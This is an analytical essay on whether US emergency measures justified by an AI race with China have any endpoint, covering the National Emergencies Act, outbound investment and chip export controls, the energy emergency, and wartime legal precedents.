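# Can emergency measures justified by an AI race ever end? The problem of the missing endpoint

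## What is the argument that AI-race emergency measures have no endpoint?

An emergency measure is a power or restriction that a government defends as an exception needed to meet a particular threat. Governments have taken such measures in wars, epidemics and banking crises. Officials in the United States have recently begun to justify them by saying that a rival state, nearly always China, is making progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and that the United States has to stay ahead. An emergency measure justified this way is an AI-race measure.

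People who accept censorship or rationing during a war expect their old freedoms back when it ends, and an armistice gives them a date from which to demand repeal. An AI race may never produce such a date. If it doesn't, emergency measures that everyone accepted as temporary could become permanent without anyone having argued that they should.

Race language is common in Washington. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance", and similar remarks from senators of both parties. But much of what they quote is an argument for lighter regulation, which is ordinary policy unless a government presents it as an exception. The problem of the missing endpoint concerns only exceptional measures.

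A government can take emergency measures without declaring an emergency. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, gives two American examples. The Insurrection Act lets a president send troops to put down unrest at home, and the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president in wartime detain and deport people born in an enemy nation. Neither law requires a declaration of emergency, but Goitein counts both as emergency powers because they give extraordinary powers for extraordinary circumstances. On this account, a president should hold such powers only until the emergency passes or Congress has had time to act.

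### Three ways for a measure to end

An emergency measure can end because an event removes the reason for it, because it reaches its expiry date, or because someone with the authority decides to stop it. Real cases tend to combine these, as a few entries in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) show.

In 1985 President Reagan declared an emergency over apartheid South Africa. Congress passed a sanctions law the next year that listed what South Africa had to do before sanctions could end, and in July 1991 President George H. W. Bush found the conditions met and revoked the emergency. This is an unusually clear example of an event ending a measure, but it still required a president to sign an order. When an emergency expires on a set date, its protections can continue under a new one. An emergency declared in June 2000 to shield Russian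 assets tied to uranium from dismantled weapons expired in June 2013, but President Obama had declared a new emergency protecting the same property a year earlier.

Sometimes an emergency measure stays in force after the reason for it is gone. Goitein recounts that President Trump declared an emergency over an "invasion" at the southern border, pronounced the invasion over, and weeks later relied on the same declaration to hand hundreds of miles of border land to the Defense Department. A measure can therefore have an endpoint without having a repeal trigger. An endpoint is an event or condition after which the reason for a measure no longer holds. A repeal trigger is an endpoint that law or politics treats as the occasion to end the measure.

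### What the National Emergencies Act provides

The main American law on emergency measures came out of an earlier worry about emergencies that never end. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the Senate set up a committee in the early 1970s to study how to end an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism". The committee found three more still in force, one of them over a postal strike. In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which ended the powers based on the old declarations after two years and set a procedure for new ones. The Act's text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

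To declare an emergency, the president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump’s Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the president must also name the laws he means to use. Goitein counts 137 provisions that a declaration can unlock. The most used is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. Presidents have used it for technology too, including in a 2023 emergency about rival countries' progress in AI and other sensitive fields.

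The emergency lapses after a year unless, in the ninety days before the anniversary, the president publishes a notice that it will go on, called a continuation, and sends it to Congress. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026), for example, Trump extended a 2019 emergency over foreign threats to the technology supply chain. He argued in two sentences that certain transactions can let foreigners exploit weaknesses in the supply chain, and that this threat "continues", so the emergency must continue as well. He gave no measure of the threat and did not describe what its absence would look like, and the Act did not require him to do either.

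Every six months, each chamber of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress treats this as an opportunity and doesn't routinely meet. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held two such reviews of the Iran emergency in 1980, under a chairman who had helped write the Act. The researchers found no public record of another discussion of ending an emergency until 2005.

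The president can end an emergency by proclamation at any time. Otherwise, Congress has to enact a joint resolution. The Act gives a committee fifteen days to consider the resolution and the full chamber three more days to vote on it, deadlines meant to prevent stalling. But each chamber may change its own rules, and Goitein reports that House leaders did so in 2025 to block every attempt to end Trump's emergencies.

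The second route used to be easier. Under the Act as passed in 1976, Congress could end an emergency by *concurrent* resolution, which takes a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* that Congress could not undo executive action in this way, and in 1985 Congress switched to the joint resolution. The president, who is often the one who declared the emergency, can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

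Congress tried to end a national emergency in 2019, after Trump declared one to pay for a border wall. The House voted 245–182 to end it and the Senate 59–41, eight votes short of the 67 needed to override a veto (Fortune, 2019). Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him, so the emergency continued (Reints, 2019). Members of Congress introduced sixteen resolutions to end emergencies between 1976 and February 2025. Only one became law, in 2023, and it ended the COVID-19 emergency.

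Members of Congress have kept trying to end emergencies, and in February 2026 the House voted to end one that Trump had used to put tariffs on Canada. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) predicted a veto if the Senate agreed. Nine days after the House vote, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA gives a president no power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that, on the government's reading of the law, only a "veto-proof majority" could restrain the president. He added that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still running, the first of them more than four decades old. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, so it is not a holding of the Court. The ruling limited what a president may do during an emergency but did not end any emergency. Goitein notes that courts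 have mostly been unwilling to second-guess whether an emergency exists.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress to use the opening to start limiting these powers. But Congress still needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, and the president had said he would use his, as Chase (2026) reported two days before the election in *Trump says he’ll become ‘Mr. Veto’ if Democrats control Congress*.

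The Act contains a date and two kinds of decision, but it sets no test for whether the threat has passed and doesn't require anyone to apply one.

### The argument in numbered form

No single author seems to have made the whole argument. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. A government justifies a measure by the AI race with a rival.
2. A measure that a government defends as an exception should end when the reason for it ends.
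3. A war has a recognisable end, which people can point to when they ask for repeal.
4. A race in capability has no such end.
5. So nothing triggers the repeal of the measure.

The first premise is factual, and one can check it by reading the reason officials gave for each measure. The third and fourth are also mostly factual, one about the history of wars and the other about how technological competition works. The second is a claim about what law or politics ought to do. The conclusion is a prediction about how presidents, legislators and voters will behave when no event forces them to decide whether to end the measures.

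Different people hold different parts of the argument. Officials themselves assert the first premise. Goitein holds a version of the second, but about emergency powers in general, without mentioning AI. The third is mostly a common assumption, though some statutes rely on it. The Alien Enemies Act, for example, applies only during a declared war or during an invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign state. Arbel and Tokson hold the fourth, and contrast AI with the space race, whose endpoint was the Moon landing. However, they are criticizing the use of race rhetoric to oppose safety regulation, and don't discuss repealing emergency powers.

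The argument has a gap. Its first four premises show at most that no *event* will trigger repeal, but a date or a decision still might. The conclusion also requires that dates and decisions work badly when they aren't tied to an event, and the record of the National Emergencies Act gives that some support. An emergency under the Act expires on its anniversary, but the president can extend it for another year with a short notice. Congress can vote to end it, but if the president objects, that takes two-thirds of both houses, and without those votes the decision is left to the person who holds the power.

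One could object that an armistice wouldn't force a president to end an emergency either, since the Act has no clause under which peace ends one. That seems right, and it suggests a more modest version of the argument. An armistice makes it awkward to keep claiming that a war justifies a measure, because opponents can point to a public fact that doesn't depend on intelligence briefings. Without such an event, opponents have the same legal routes but a much weaker case, and a president can more easily justify continuing the emergency.

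The second premise is also less simple than it looks. If emergency powers are for the period before Congress has had time to act, as Goitein holds, then the justification for an AI-race measure could run out while the race is still going, because after several years the race is no longer a surprise and Congress has had time to consider it. Every emergency measure would then have an endpoint of a sort, however AI development goes. But Congress might use that time to codify the measure, meaning turn it into an ordinary statute, and the restriction would then remain after the emergency ended.

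### "It never ends" and "nobody can tell"

The fourth premise can mean two things, which people confuse. It can mean that the race is open-ended, so that each advance changes who is ahead and there is no last step. Arbel and Tokson say this when they write that military AI development has "no fixed endpoint". Or it can mean that the race might well end, but only a few insiders would know. If one country gained a lead that its rival could never close, or the two reached rough equality and stayed there, the evidence would be in classified programmes and company data centres, and both governments might have reasons to keep quiet about it.

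The remedy depends on which problem it is. If the race could end but nobody could tell, an inspector or test that both sides trusted could establish that it had. If the race has no last step, better measurement won't find one, and people would have to create an endpoint by agreeing to change the contest or by setting a deadline. In day-to-day politics, either problem helps keep an emergency measure in place, because a president who continues it has only to state that the threat persists.

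Another possibility is that nobody has decided what winning means. "Dominance" comes in degrees, so two officials with perfect information about American and Chinese AI could still disagree about whether the United States had achieved it. This problem is much easier to fix than the other two, if a government wants to.

### Emergencies about AI itself

Some AI emergencies are not about a race. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said on the Senate floor that "in my view AI is a national emergency". The speech had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can declare one under the Act, and that no vote followed. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. He plans to reintroduce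 it in January 2027.

Sanders warned about what AI might do to people, whoever builds it. His speech covered lost jobs and attacks on infrastructure, but the largest fear was that AI "could escape human control", as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. China's progress was not the reason for his alarm, and he has called for working with China on AI safety, according to Curi (2026) in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*.

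If China gave up AI research tomorrow, the reason for an AI-race measure would be gone, but Sanders's reason would remain. His reason would disappear if researchers showed that they could reliably control very capable systems, but the reason based on the race would not. Sanders's kind of emergency may not have an obvious end either, since people would argue about what counts as reliable control, but it depends on different evidence. People who cite the race also tend to favor speed, while those who share Sanders's concern tend to favor a pause. Still, both reasons can support the same measure. A government could defend limits on advanced chip exports as a way both to stay ahead of a rival and to keep dangerous systems from spreading, and when one reason expired it could keep citing the other.

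## When do the AI-race measures now in force say they will end?

None of the main American measures ends when a particular event happens in the AI race. One law expires on December 18, 2032. The emergencies lapse after a year unless the president continues them, as presidents have done. The export controls on advanced chips have no expiry date. Officials tie a couple of the six measures in the table only loosely to a race.

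| Measure | Threat or aim that officials named | When it ends | Renewals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14105 (August 2023): limits on investing in Chinese technology companies | Rivals' advances in sensitive technologies, including AI | Each August 9, unless the president continues it | Three (2024, 2025, 2026) |
| COINS Act (December 2025): the same limits in an ordinary law | Rivals' use of American capital for military and surveillance technology | December 18, 2032, unless Congress renews it | None yet |
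| Supply-chain emergency (May 2019) | Foreigners exploiting weaknesses in information technology | Each May 15, unless the president continues it | Seven (2020 to 2026) |
| Chip export controls (October 2022, last tightened November 2026) | Rivals' use of advanced chips; in 2022, keeping the largest possible lead | No date | None needed |
| Energy emergency (January 2025) | Too little energy, with demand rising because of new technology | Each January 20, unless the president continues it | Still in use after its first anniversary |
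| Orders keeping power plants open (from May 2025) | Regional shortages of electricity | After at most 90 days, unless the energy secretary renews them | At least two for the first plant |

### The emergency over rivals' technology

Executive Order 14105 is the nearest thing to a declared AI-race emergency. President Biden signed it on August 9, 2023, and it led to a ban on some American investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum computing. Investors have to notify the Treasury of certain other investments in these companies. The program is fairly small. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months.

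Biden explained the restrictions in the White House's *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). He found that "countries of concern" (the order lists only China) were acquiring the world's leading technologies in pursuit of military dominance, and that American investors could speed this up, partly through the contacts, managerial help and prestige that come with their money. He also called open investment "a cornerstone of our economic policy", so he was presenting the restrictions as an exception.

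The threat Biden declared was those countries' "advancement" in sensitive technologies. He didn't claim that China was ahead, or that it would become dangerous at a particular level of capability, so the threat doesn't depend on who is winning. If American companies doubled their lead next year while Chinese companies also made some progress, the stated reason for the order would still hold. It would cease to hold only if Chinese technology stopped improving, or if the improvements stopped being useful to the Chinese military and security services.

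Biden's order requires the Treasury secretary to report to the president at least once a year on how well the restrictions work and how far the countries of concern have advanced. The secretary can recommend removing a country or a technology from the list, but the order sets no standard for doing so.

Biden continued the emergency on August 6, 2024, according to the Treasury Department, and President Trump continued it in notices dated August 6, 2025 and August 3, 2026. Trump's notices give the same justification word for word, except for the dates. Both cite "ongoing activities, such as the comprehensive, long-term strategies" through which rival countries support sensitive technologies. Neither names AI or describes anything that happened during the previous year.

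It is hard to say what would count as the end of a long-term strategy. Governments seldom announce that they have given one up, and a rival might not believe them if they did. Even if Beijing signed an arms agreement or cut a research budget, an American president could reasonably hold that the strategy was still in progress. Trump's notices also cover countries that "have the ability to exploit" American investments, so the threat he described would remain even if China stopped exploiting them.

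A president might still end the emergency if, for instance, a new government in Beijing separated its civilian technology companies from its military. But Congress listed in advance what South Africa had to do before sanctions could end, and nobody has written such a list for China, so each president decides what would be enough.

### The same controls in a law that expires

In December 2025 Congress put the investment controls into an ordinary statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act includes a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The whole law "shall cease to have any force or effect" seven years after enactment (U.S. Congress, *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security*, 2025).

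Congress broadened the controls when it codified them. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) lists supercomputing, hypersonic systems (very fast missiles and aircraft) and five more countries among the additions. Adding the countries changes little in practice, because American sanctions already block most investment there, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025).

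The Act also made the controls harder to remove early. Before it passed, a president could have ended the program by revoking the order or by not publishing the notice due each August. Ending the program now would effectively require Congress to act, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026).

The Act's seven-year limit is probably a more serious deadline than the emergency's expiry date, even though the emergency formally expires sooner. A president can renew the emergency alone, but renewing the Act in 2032 will take a majority in both chambers and the president's signature.

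The Act does not tie the year 2032 to any expected change in the rivalry. The law firm HSF Kramer guesses that the date reflects a hope for "a friendlier, less contentious world". Latham & Watkins sees the Act as a sign that both parties want investment screening to be "a permanent fixture" of national security regulation. Both could be right, since Congress can hope for a friendlier world and still renew the law if it doesn't get one.

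Congress can tie a measure to an event, and it did so elsewhere in the same defense bill. According to Cleary Gottlieb, a section on fentanyl requires the president to prioritize identifying Chinese people involved in making and shipping the drug. That duty lasts until he certifies that China is "no longer the primary source of fentanyl". The bill also repealed a set of sanctions on Syria, which would return if the new Syrian government failed to meet a list of security obligations.

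The COINS Act includes an event of this kind for Venezuela, but not for China. It counts Venezuela as a country of concern only "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro". Maduro lost power within a month of the Act's passage, but both HSF Kramer and Cleary Gottlieb thought it unclear how this would affect Venezuela's status. So even when a law names an event, people can still disagree about whether it has happened or what officials must do next.

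The controls may soon lose one of their few measurable limits. The current rule forbids investment in Chinese AI systems only if developers build them for certain uses or train them with more than a set amount of computing power. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed to ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, as described in WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The department now calls these "super intelligence systems", but the definition covers anything that runs on an AI model, including industrial robots and self-driving cars. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the Treasury dropped the computing threshold because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models.

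The threshold set no endpoint and was going out of date, but it identified which systems were considered dangerous. A company or a member of Congress could therefore argue that a given system was harmless, which is harder to do under a ban on everything.

The proposal would also add biotechnology, including companies that use biological systems to make vaccines or biofuel. Even if the AI race ended, officials would still have reasons to keep that part of the program.

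### What the emergency still adds

Congress has now authorized the investment controls itself, through the COINS Act. Trump still continued the emergency eight months after signing the Act, in a notice that doesn't mention it.

The emergency is still useful for now. The Treasury made the current rule under it, and HSF Kramer points out that this rule stays in force until the department replaces it. The Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to do so. If the emergency had lapsed in August 2026, an investor could have argued that the rule had lost part of its legal basis. The COINS Act might have been a sufficient answer, but the government would have had to argue that in court.

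Another possible reason to keep it is to preserve the option of prosecuting investors. The existing program takes its civil and criminal penalties from IEEPA, the emergency powers law that Biden relied on. The COINS Act provides for fines of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, and lets the Treasury force investors to sell. But Latham & Watkins finds it ambiguous whether criminal penalties will survive once the new regulations are in place.

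The emergency could also outlast the Act. The COINS Act includes a provision that it doesn't limit the president's other powers. If Congress lets the Act expire in December 2032 while the emergency is still running, a president could try to bring back much of the program under IEEPA the next day. This has happened before with American export controls. When the statute behind them expired in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep them in force. Congress didn't pass a permanent replacement until 2018.

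The Act covers more countries and technologies than the order does, and it lets the Treasury add further technologies by regulation. The remaining reasons to keep the order are its use as a temporary bridge, some doubt about criminal law, and insurance against Congress changing its mind. None of these amounts to much of an emergency. The insurance is the hardest to defend, because it would let a president keep restrictions that Congress had chosen not to renew.

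If emergency powers are for the time before Congress can act, as Goitein argues, this emergency lost its justification in December 2025, or will lose it when the new regulations take effect. The Treasury's deadline for those regulations falls about five months before the emergency's next anniversary, August 9, 2027. If the department meets the deadline and the president still continues the emergency, he will no longer be able to defend it as a stopgap.

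### The supply-chain emergency

Trump declared the 2019 emergency over information technology because of spying and sabotage. In the order, he found that "foreign adversaries" were creating and exploiting weaknesses in the equipment and services that Americans use. The order lets the Commerce Department block purchases of such technology. In January 2025, the department used that power to ban Chinese software for self-driving cars. The software is an AI product, but the department was worried about what the cars might record or do, not about China's place in an AI race.

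So this emergency fits the definition of an AI-race measure poorly. It is useful mainly for showing how a stated threat can change over seven renewals. Trump's May 2025 notice was still about technology from companies controlled by "foreign adversaries". In the May 2026 notice, he dropped that phrase and referred to transactions "involving a foreign country or foreign national", which, read literally, covers every foreign country, including Canada.

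The 2019 order still limits what officials may block to technology connected with adversaries, so the new wording probably doesn't widen their powers. But the only endpoint the older wording suggested was a country no longer being an adversary, and the new wording removes it because a country will always be foreign.

### Chip controls and the size of the lead

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department imposed the core of these controls in October 2022 under a 2018 export control law. That law has no expiry date and doesn't depend on a declared emergency, so nobody has to renew the controls. They are emergency measures only in the loose sense that officials defend them as exceptions to a general policy of selling American technology abroad.

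Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the aim in a speech in September 2022. He said the United States had for years followed a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

The old policy had no endpoint either, but it gave each restriction a rough lifespan. If American companies are selling their fifth generation of a chip and the government wants to stay two generations ahead, it can allow sales of the third generation to rivals, then the fourth when the sixth arrives. Anyone who knows the products can check whether the government is doing this. Under the new aim, the third generation might stay under control indefinitely, because selling it to a rival would make the lead smaller than it could be.

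The word "possible" can be read as a limit on adding controls, but it doesn't establish when the existing ones have achieved their purpose. Controls reduce American companies' sales and give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips, so at some point a tighter control could shrink the lead, which is a good reason to stop adding them.

Presidents have still loosened chip controls. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chip, so the decision looked a little like the old sliding scale, but Trump presented it as a deal. This is some evidence against the idea that race measures only tighten. Rhodium Group expects the stakes of the competition to firmly limit such deals and sees the October investment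 proposal as confirmation.

The most recent change, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also tightened export controls. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on computers in other countries. Since November 19, data centers have needed a license to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand might pass such chips on, the rule also requires licenses for shipping them to those countries, with exceptions for some American companies.

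Lawyers call this an "interim final rule" because the department put it into force before considering public comments. The word "interim" does not mean that the rule is temporary. The October 2022 controls also began as an interim final rule.

In the same announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the United States "the global leader" in this technology. The government was tightening a race measure while saying the country was ahead, which makes sense if the aim is the largest possible lead. It also means that being ahead isn't by itself a reason to stop.

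The goal of "dominance" has the same problem. In January 2025 Trump signed an order making it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Six months later, in the preface to his AI Action Plan, he wrote that the country must "achieve and maintain" unchallenged technological dominance. The order implies that the United States is already dominant, while the preface implies that it isn't yet. This makes little difference to the endpoint, because under both, the country has to stay dominant once it gets there. In another order that July, quoted by Ballotpedia in *Executive Order* (2025), Trump expected AI to shape national security and competitiveness "for decades to come".

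These are policy documents, and the last two promote American AI more than they restrict anyone. The July order doesn't invoke an emergency law. But officials cite the documents' aims to defend particular restrictions, and an aim that has to be met forever can justify a permanent restriction.

### Does the energy emergency rest on the AI race?

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. In the order, he cited an inadequate supply of energy, which he expected to get worse because of demand from "the next generation of technology", but he didn't mention AI. He made the AI race part of his public case for the emergency three days later, when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the United States needed to double its energy supply for AI, that it was competing with China, and that he would use emergency powers to get power plants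 built quickly.

In February 2025 the Senate voted 52–47 against ending the national energy emergency. On February 11, 2026, after the emergency's first anniversary, Trump cited it in an order telling the military to buy electricity from coal plants under long-term contracts, according to Blank Rome's *President Donald Trump Executive Order Tracker*. The emergency could lapse on its next anniversary, January 20, 2027, but if the contracts run for many years, that wouldn't necessarily end them.

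The orders that keep old power plants open are issued under a different law, the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary require a plant to run during an electricity emergency, such as a shortage or a sudden rise in demand. If running it would break environmental rules, the order can last no more than 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright first issued such an order in May 2025 to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan running, about a week before its owner planned to close it. He renewed the order in August and again in November. By the end of the year he had issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. Ending the national energy emergency wouldn't end these orders, since they don't depend on it.

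The stated legal reason for the Campbell order was a risk of power shortages in the Midwest. In April 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to make more use of the emergency authority behind such orders, and he blamed rising electricity demand partly on "the expansion of artificial intelligence data centers". Wright has said "the AI race" will require much more round-the-clock electricity. But a data center uses as much power whether or not China has one too, so an official could defend the plant orders without mentioning a race.

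In principle, it is easier to tell when an electricity shortage has ended than when a rival's strategy has. Regional grid operators publish estimates of future spare capacity, and a government could promise to end its measures when that margin reached a certain level. The race makes that promise harder to keep, because if the aim is to have enough power for American companies to outbuild Chinese ones, the amount needed will rise with every data center that either country plans.

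### Comparable measures in other democracies

No other democracy seems to have declared an emergency over a rival's progress in AI. The closest parallel to the American investment controls is a January 2025 recommendation by the European Commission, which asked EU member states to review their companies' investments outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies, the same three fields as in Biden's order. Final reports were due by June 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb. Because the Commission only recommended gathering information, the measure doesn't ban any investment, and no government needs to repeal it.

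Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, began in 2023 to require licenses for exporting some advanced machines. The United States had pressed both to do so, mainly to keep the machines from China. Both governments added the machines to their ordinary export control lists, which officials can revise as the technology changes, without naming China in the rules or declaring an emergency. Since 2022, a permanent national security law has allowed the British government to review and block purchases of stakes in AI companies by buyers from any country.

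These governments may also be slow to lift their restrictions, since an ordinary law without an expiry date can last as long as an emergency that a president renews every year. But they haven't asked the public to accept the restrictions as a temporary exception, so nobody can accuse these governments of breaking a promise to end them. For now, the argument about a missing endpoint applies almost entirely to the United States.

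## Do wars really supply the endpoint that races lack?

Wars supply that endpoint only partly. Most wars end visibly, and a race may never do so. But American war powers have often outlasted the fighting by years, sometimes decades. An armistice ends such a power only if Congress has written that into the law.

### How far apart the endings can fall

"The end of the war" can mean that soldiers have stopped shooting, that the two sides have agreed to suspend the fighting (an armistice), or that they have settled the terms on which they will live afterwards (a peace treaty). But someone waiting to get a freedom back cares about the day the government's war powers run out.

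Torreon (2015), in *U.S. Periods of War and Dates of Recent Conflicts*, collected the official American dates for the Second World War:

| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | May 7, 1945 | September 2, 1945 |
| President Truman declares hostilities over | December 31, 1946 | December 31, 1946 |
| Peace treaty | None | Signed September 8, 1951 |
| State of war legally ends | October 19, 1951 | April 28, 1952 |

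Germany and Japan surrendered outright. Italy signed an armistice in September 1943, but the German army stayed and fighting continued there for about twenty months. Congress legally ended the war with Germany more than six years after Germany's surrender, using a joint resolution because there was no peace treaty.

The war powers had no single end date. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* (2014) lists statutes that take effect when Congress declares war, when a state of war exists or when a president declares a national emergency. When Truman declared hostilities over at the end of 1946, he added that "a state of war still exists". His proclamation ended the powers that Congress had tied to the end of hostilities, but those that depended on a state of war continued.

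### Two rulings from 1948

Kurt Ludecke was a German Nazi who fell out with other party members and escaped from a concentration camp in 1934. He moved to the United States and published a book, *I Knew Hitler*. Officials arrested him the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor and later interned him. In January 1946, eight months after Germany surrendered, the attorney general ordered his deportation under the Alien Enemies Act, on the ground that the United States was still in a declared war. Ludecke argued that the power to deport him under the act had ended when the fighting stopped.

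In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Ludecke by five votes to four. "War does not cease with a cease-fire order," Justice Frankfurter wrote. A war can end by treaty, legislation or presidential proclamation, and he considered each of these "a political act" that judges should leave to the president and Congress. He also reasoned that a deportation power that ended with the fighting would be nearly useless, because a government can hardly deport people to an enemy country while the fighting continues. He declined to say whether a court could ever find that a war "merely formally kept alive" had in fact ended.

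Justice Black, dissenting, called the continuing war "a pure fiction". Germany had no army and no government of its own, and the United States and its allies were running the country. Truman himself had told Congress in March 1948 that almost three years had passed since the end of the war. Black also pointed out that after the First World War the attorney general had told Congress he could not deport interned Germans under this same law, and that Congress had then passed a new one, which gave them hearings. (Frankfurter read the attorney general's letters differently.)

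Few public facts are clearer than Germany's surrender, but Black still lost. Another 530 people under deportation orders were waiting for the result.

Frankfurter noted in a footnote that Congress can avoid the problem by making a law expire on "a day certain or a defined event". It had written some earlier war powers to end when a peace treaty was ratified or the president issued a proclamation. If Congress ties a power only to the existence of a war, politicians decide when the war is over. The emergency over rivals' technology works much the same way, because it depends on a threat that the president alone assesses each August.

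Four months before *Ludecke*, the justices had ruled on the case of a landlord who also argued that the war was over. Congress had passed a rent control law in 1947, after Truman declared hostilities over. The day after the law took effect, the Cloyd W. Miller Company demanded rent increases of 40 and 60 percent from tenants in Cleveland. A federal judge sided with the company, reasoning that Truman's proclamation had begun a "peace-in-fact" and that Congress could no longer use its war power to control rents.

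The Supreme Court reversed this ruling in *Woods v. Cloyd Miller Co.* (1948). The war had worsened a housing shortage, because building materials went to military projects and then large numbers of veterans came home needing homes. Justice Douglas wrote that Congress could still deal with a problem the war had caused. But he acknowledged that people may feel the economic effects of a modern war for "years and years", and that if Congress could use its war power to treat all of them, that power might "swallow up all other powers of Congress". Douglas denied that the ruling went so far. He came closest to setting a limit when he noted that the war was "a direct and immediate cause" of the shortage and that courts could review such claims.

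Justice Jackson agreed with the result but was more worried. He wrote in a concurrence (reprinted in *Wood v. Miller*, Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013) that if war powers last as long as a war's effects, they are "as permanent as the war debts". He also wouldn't let a government prolong its powers just by keeping a finished war legally alive. He thought this war was not finished, since the United States still had armies abroad and had made no peace terms. He also voted with the majority in *Ludecke*.

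The rent law did have a workable endpoint, but it depended on the housing market. The official in charge could lift controls in any area once new construction, or anything else, had met the need there. Tenants and landlords could judge whether apartments were still scarce in Cleveland, regardless of the terms of peace with Germany.

### Korea's armistice and Truman's emergency

Representatives of the United Nations and the communist side signed an armistice in the Korean War on July 27, 1953, but no peace treaty followed. Congress had never declared war, so it had no declared state of war to end.

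The armistice also did not end the emergency over "communist imperialism" that Truman had declared in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the war. A Senate committee found that emergency still in force in the 1970s, and the powers that rested on it lasted until 1978, 25 years after the armistice.

The Korean War prompted that emergency, but Truman gave a wider reason for it, the threat of communist imperialism. Someone who asked for repeal in August 1953 could point to the armistice, and an official could reasonably answer that the wider threat remained. So the end of a war supplies an endpoint only for measures that a government has justified by that war. If the government justifies them by a long rivalry instead, they lack an endpoint just as measures justified by an AI race do, whether or not there is fighting.

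### A war with nobody to sign

The war on terror is probably the closest military parallel to an open-ended race. On September 14, 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determined had carried out or aided the attacks, or had harbored the people responsible. Congress didn't name an enemy or set an expiry date. Many members believed they were allowing force only against people with an actual connection to the attacks, according to Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*. (AUMF stands for "authorization for use of military force".)

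An early difficulty was how long the military could hold prisoners. Armies traditionally keep captured fighters until the war is over so that they can't return to battle, a rule that assumes the war will end. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court considered the detention of Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, accepted that the 2001 authorization allowed detention for as long as the conflict lasted, but warned that this understanding "may unravel" if the conflict proved "entirely unlike" the wars behind the traditional rule. She noted that, on the government's view, Hamdi could be held for the rest of his life if officials did not consider the war won for two generations.

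Eight years later the Pentagon's chief lawyer tried to describe an ending. In *The conflict against al Qaeda and its affiliates*, a speech at Oxford, Johnson (2012) reviewed how earlier wars had ended. Lee's soldiers stacked their arms at Appomattox, and in 1991 American and Iraqi generals settled a permanent cease-fire in two hours. Al-Qaeda would never sign a peace treaty, Johnson said, and the United States couldn't capture or kill everyone who claimed to belong to it. He instead proposed a "tipping point", when the United States had killed or captured so many leaders and operatives that al-Qaeda could no longer attempt a strategic attack on the country. Police and intelligence agencies would then take over most of the work, with the military in reserve.

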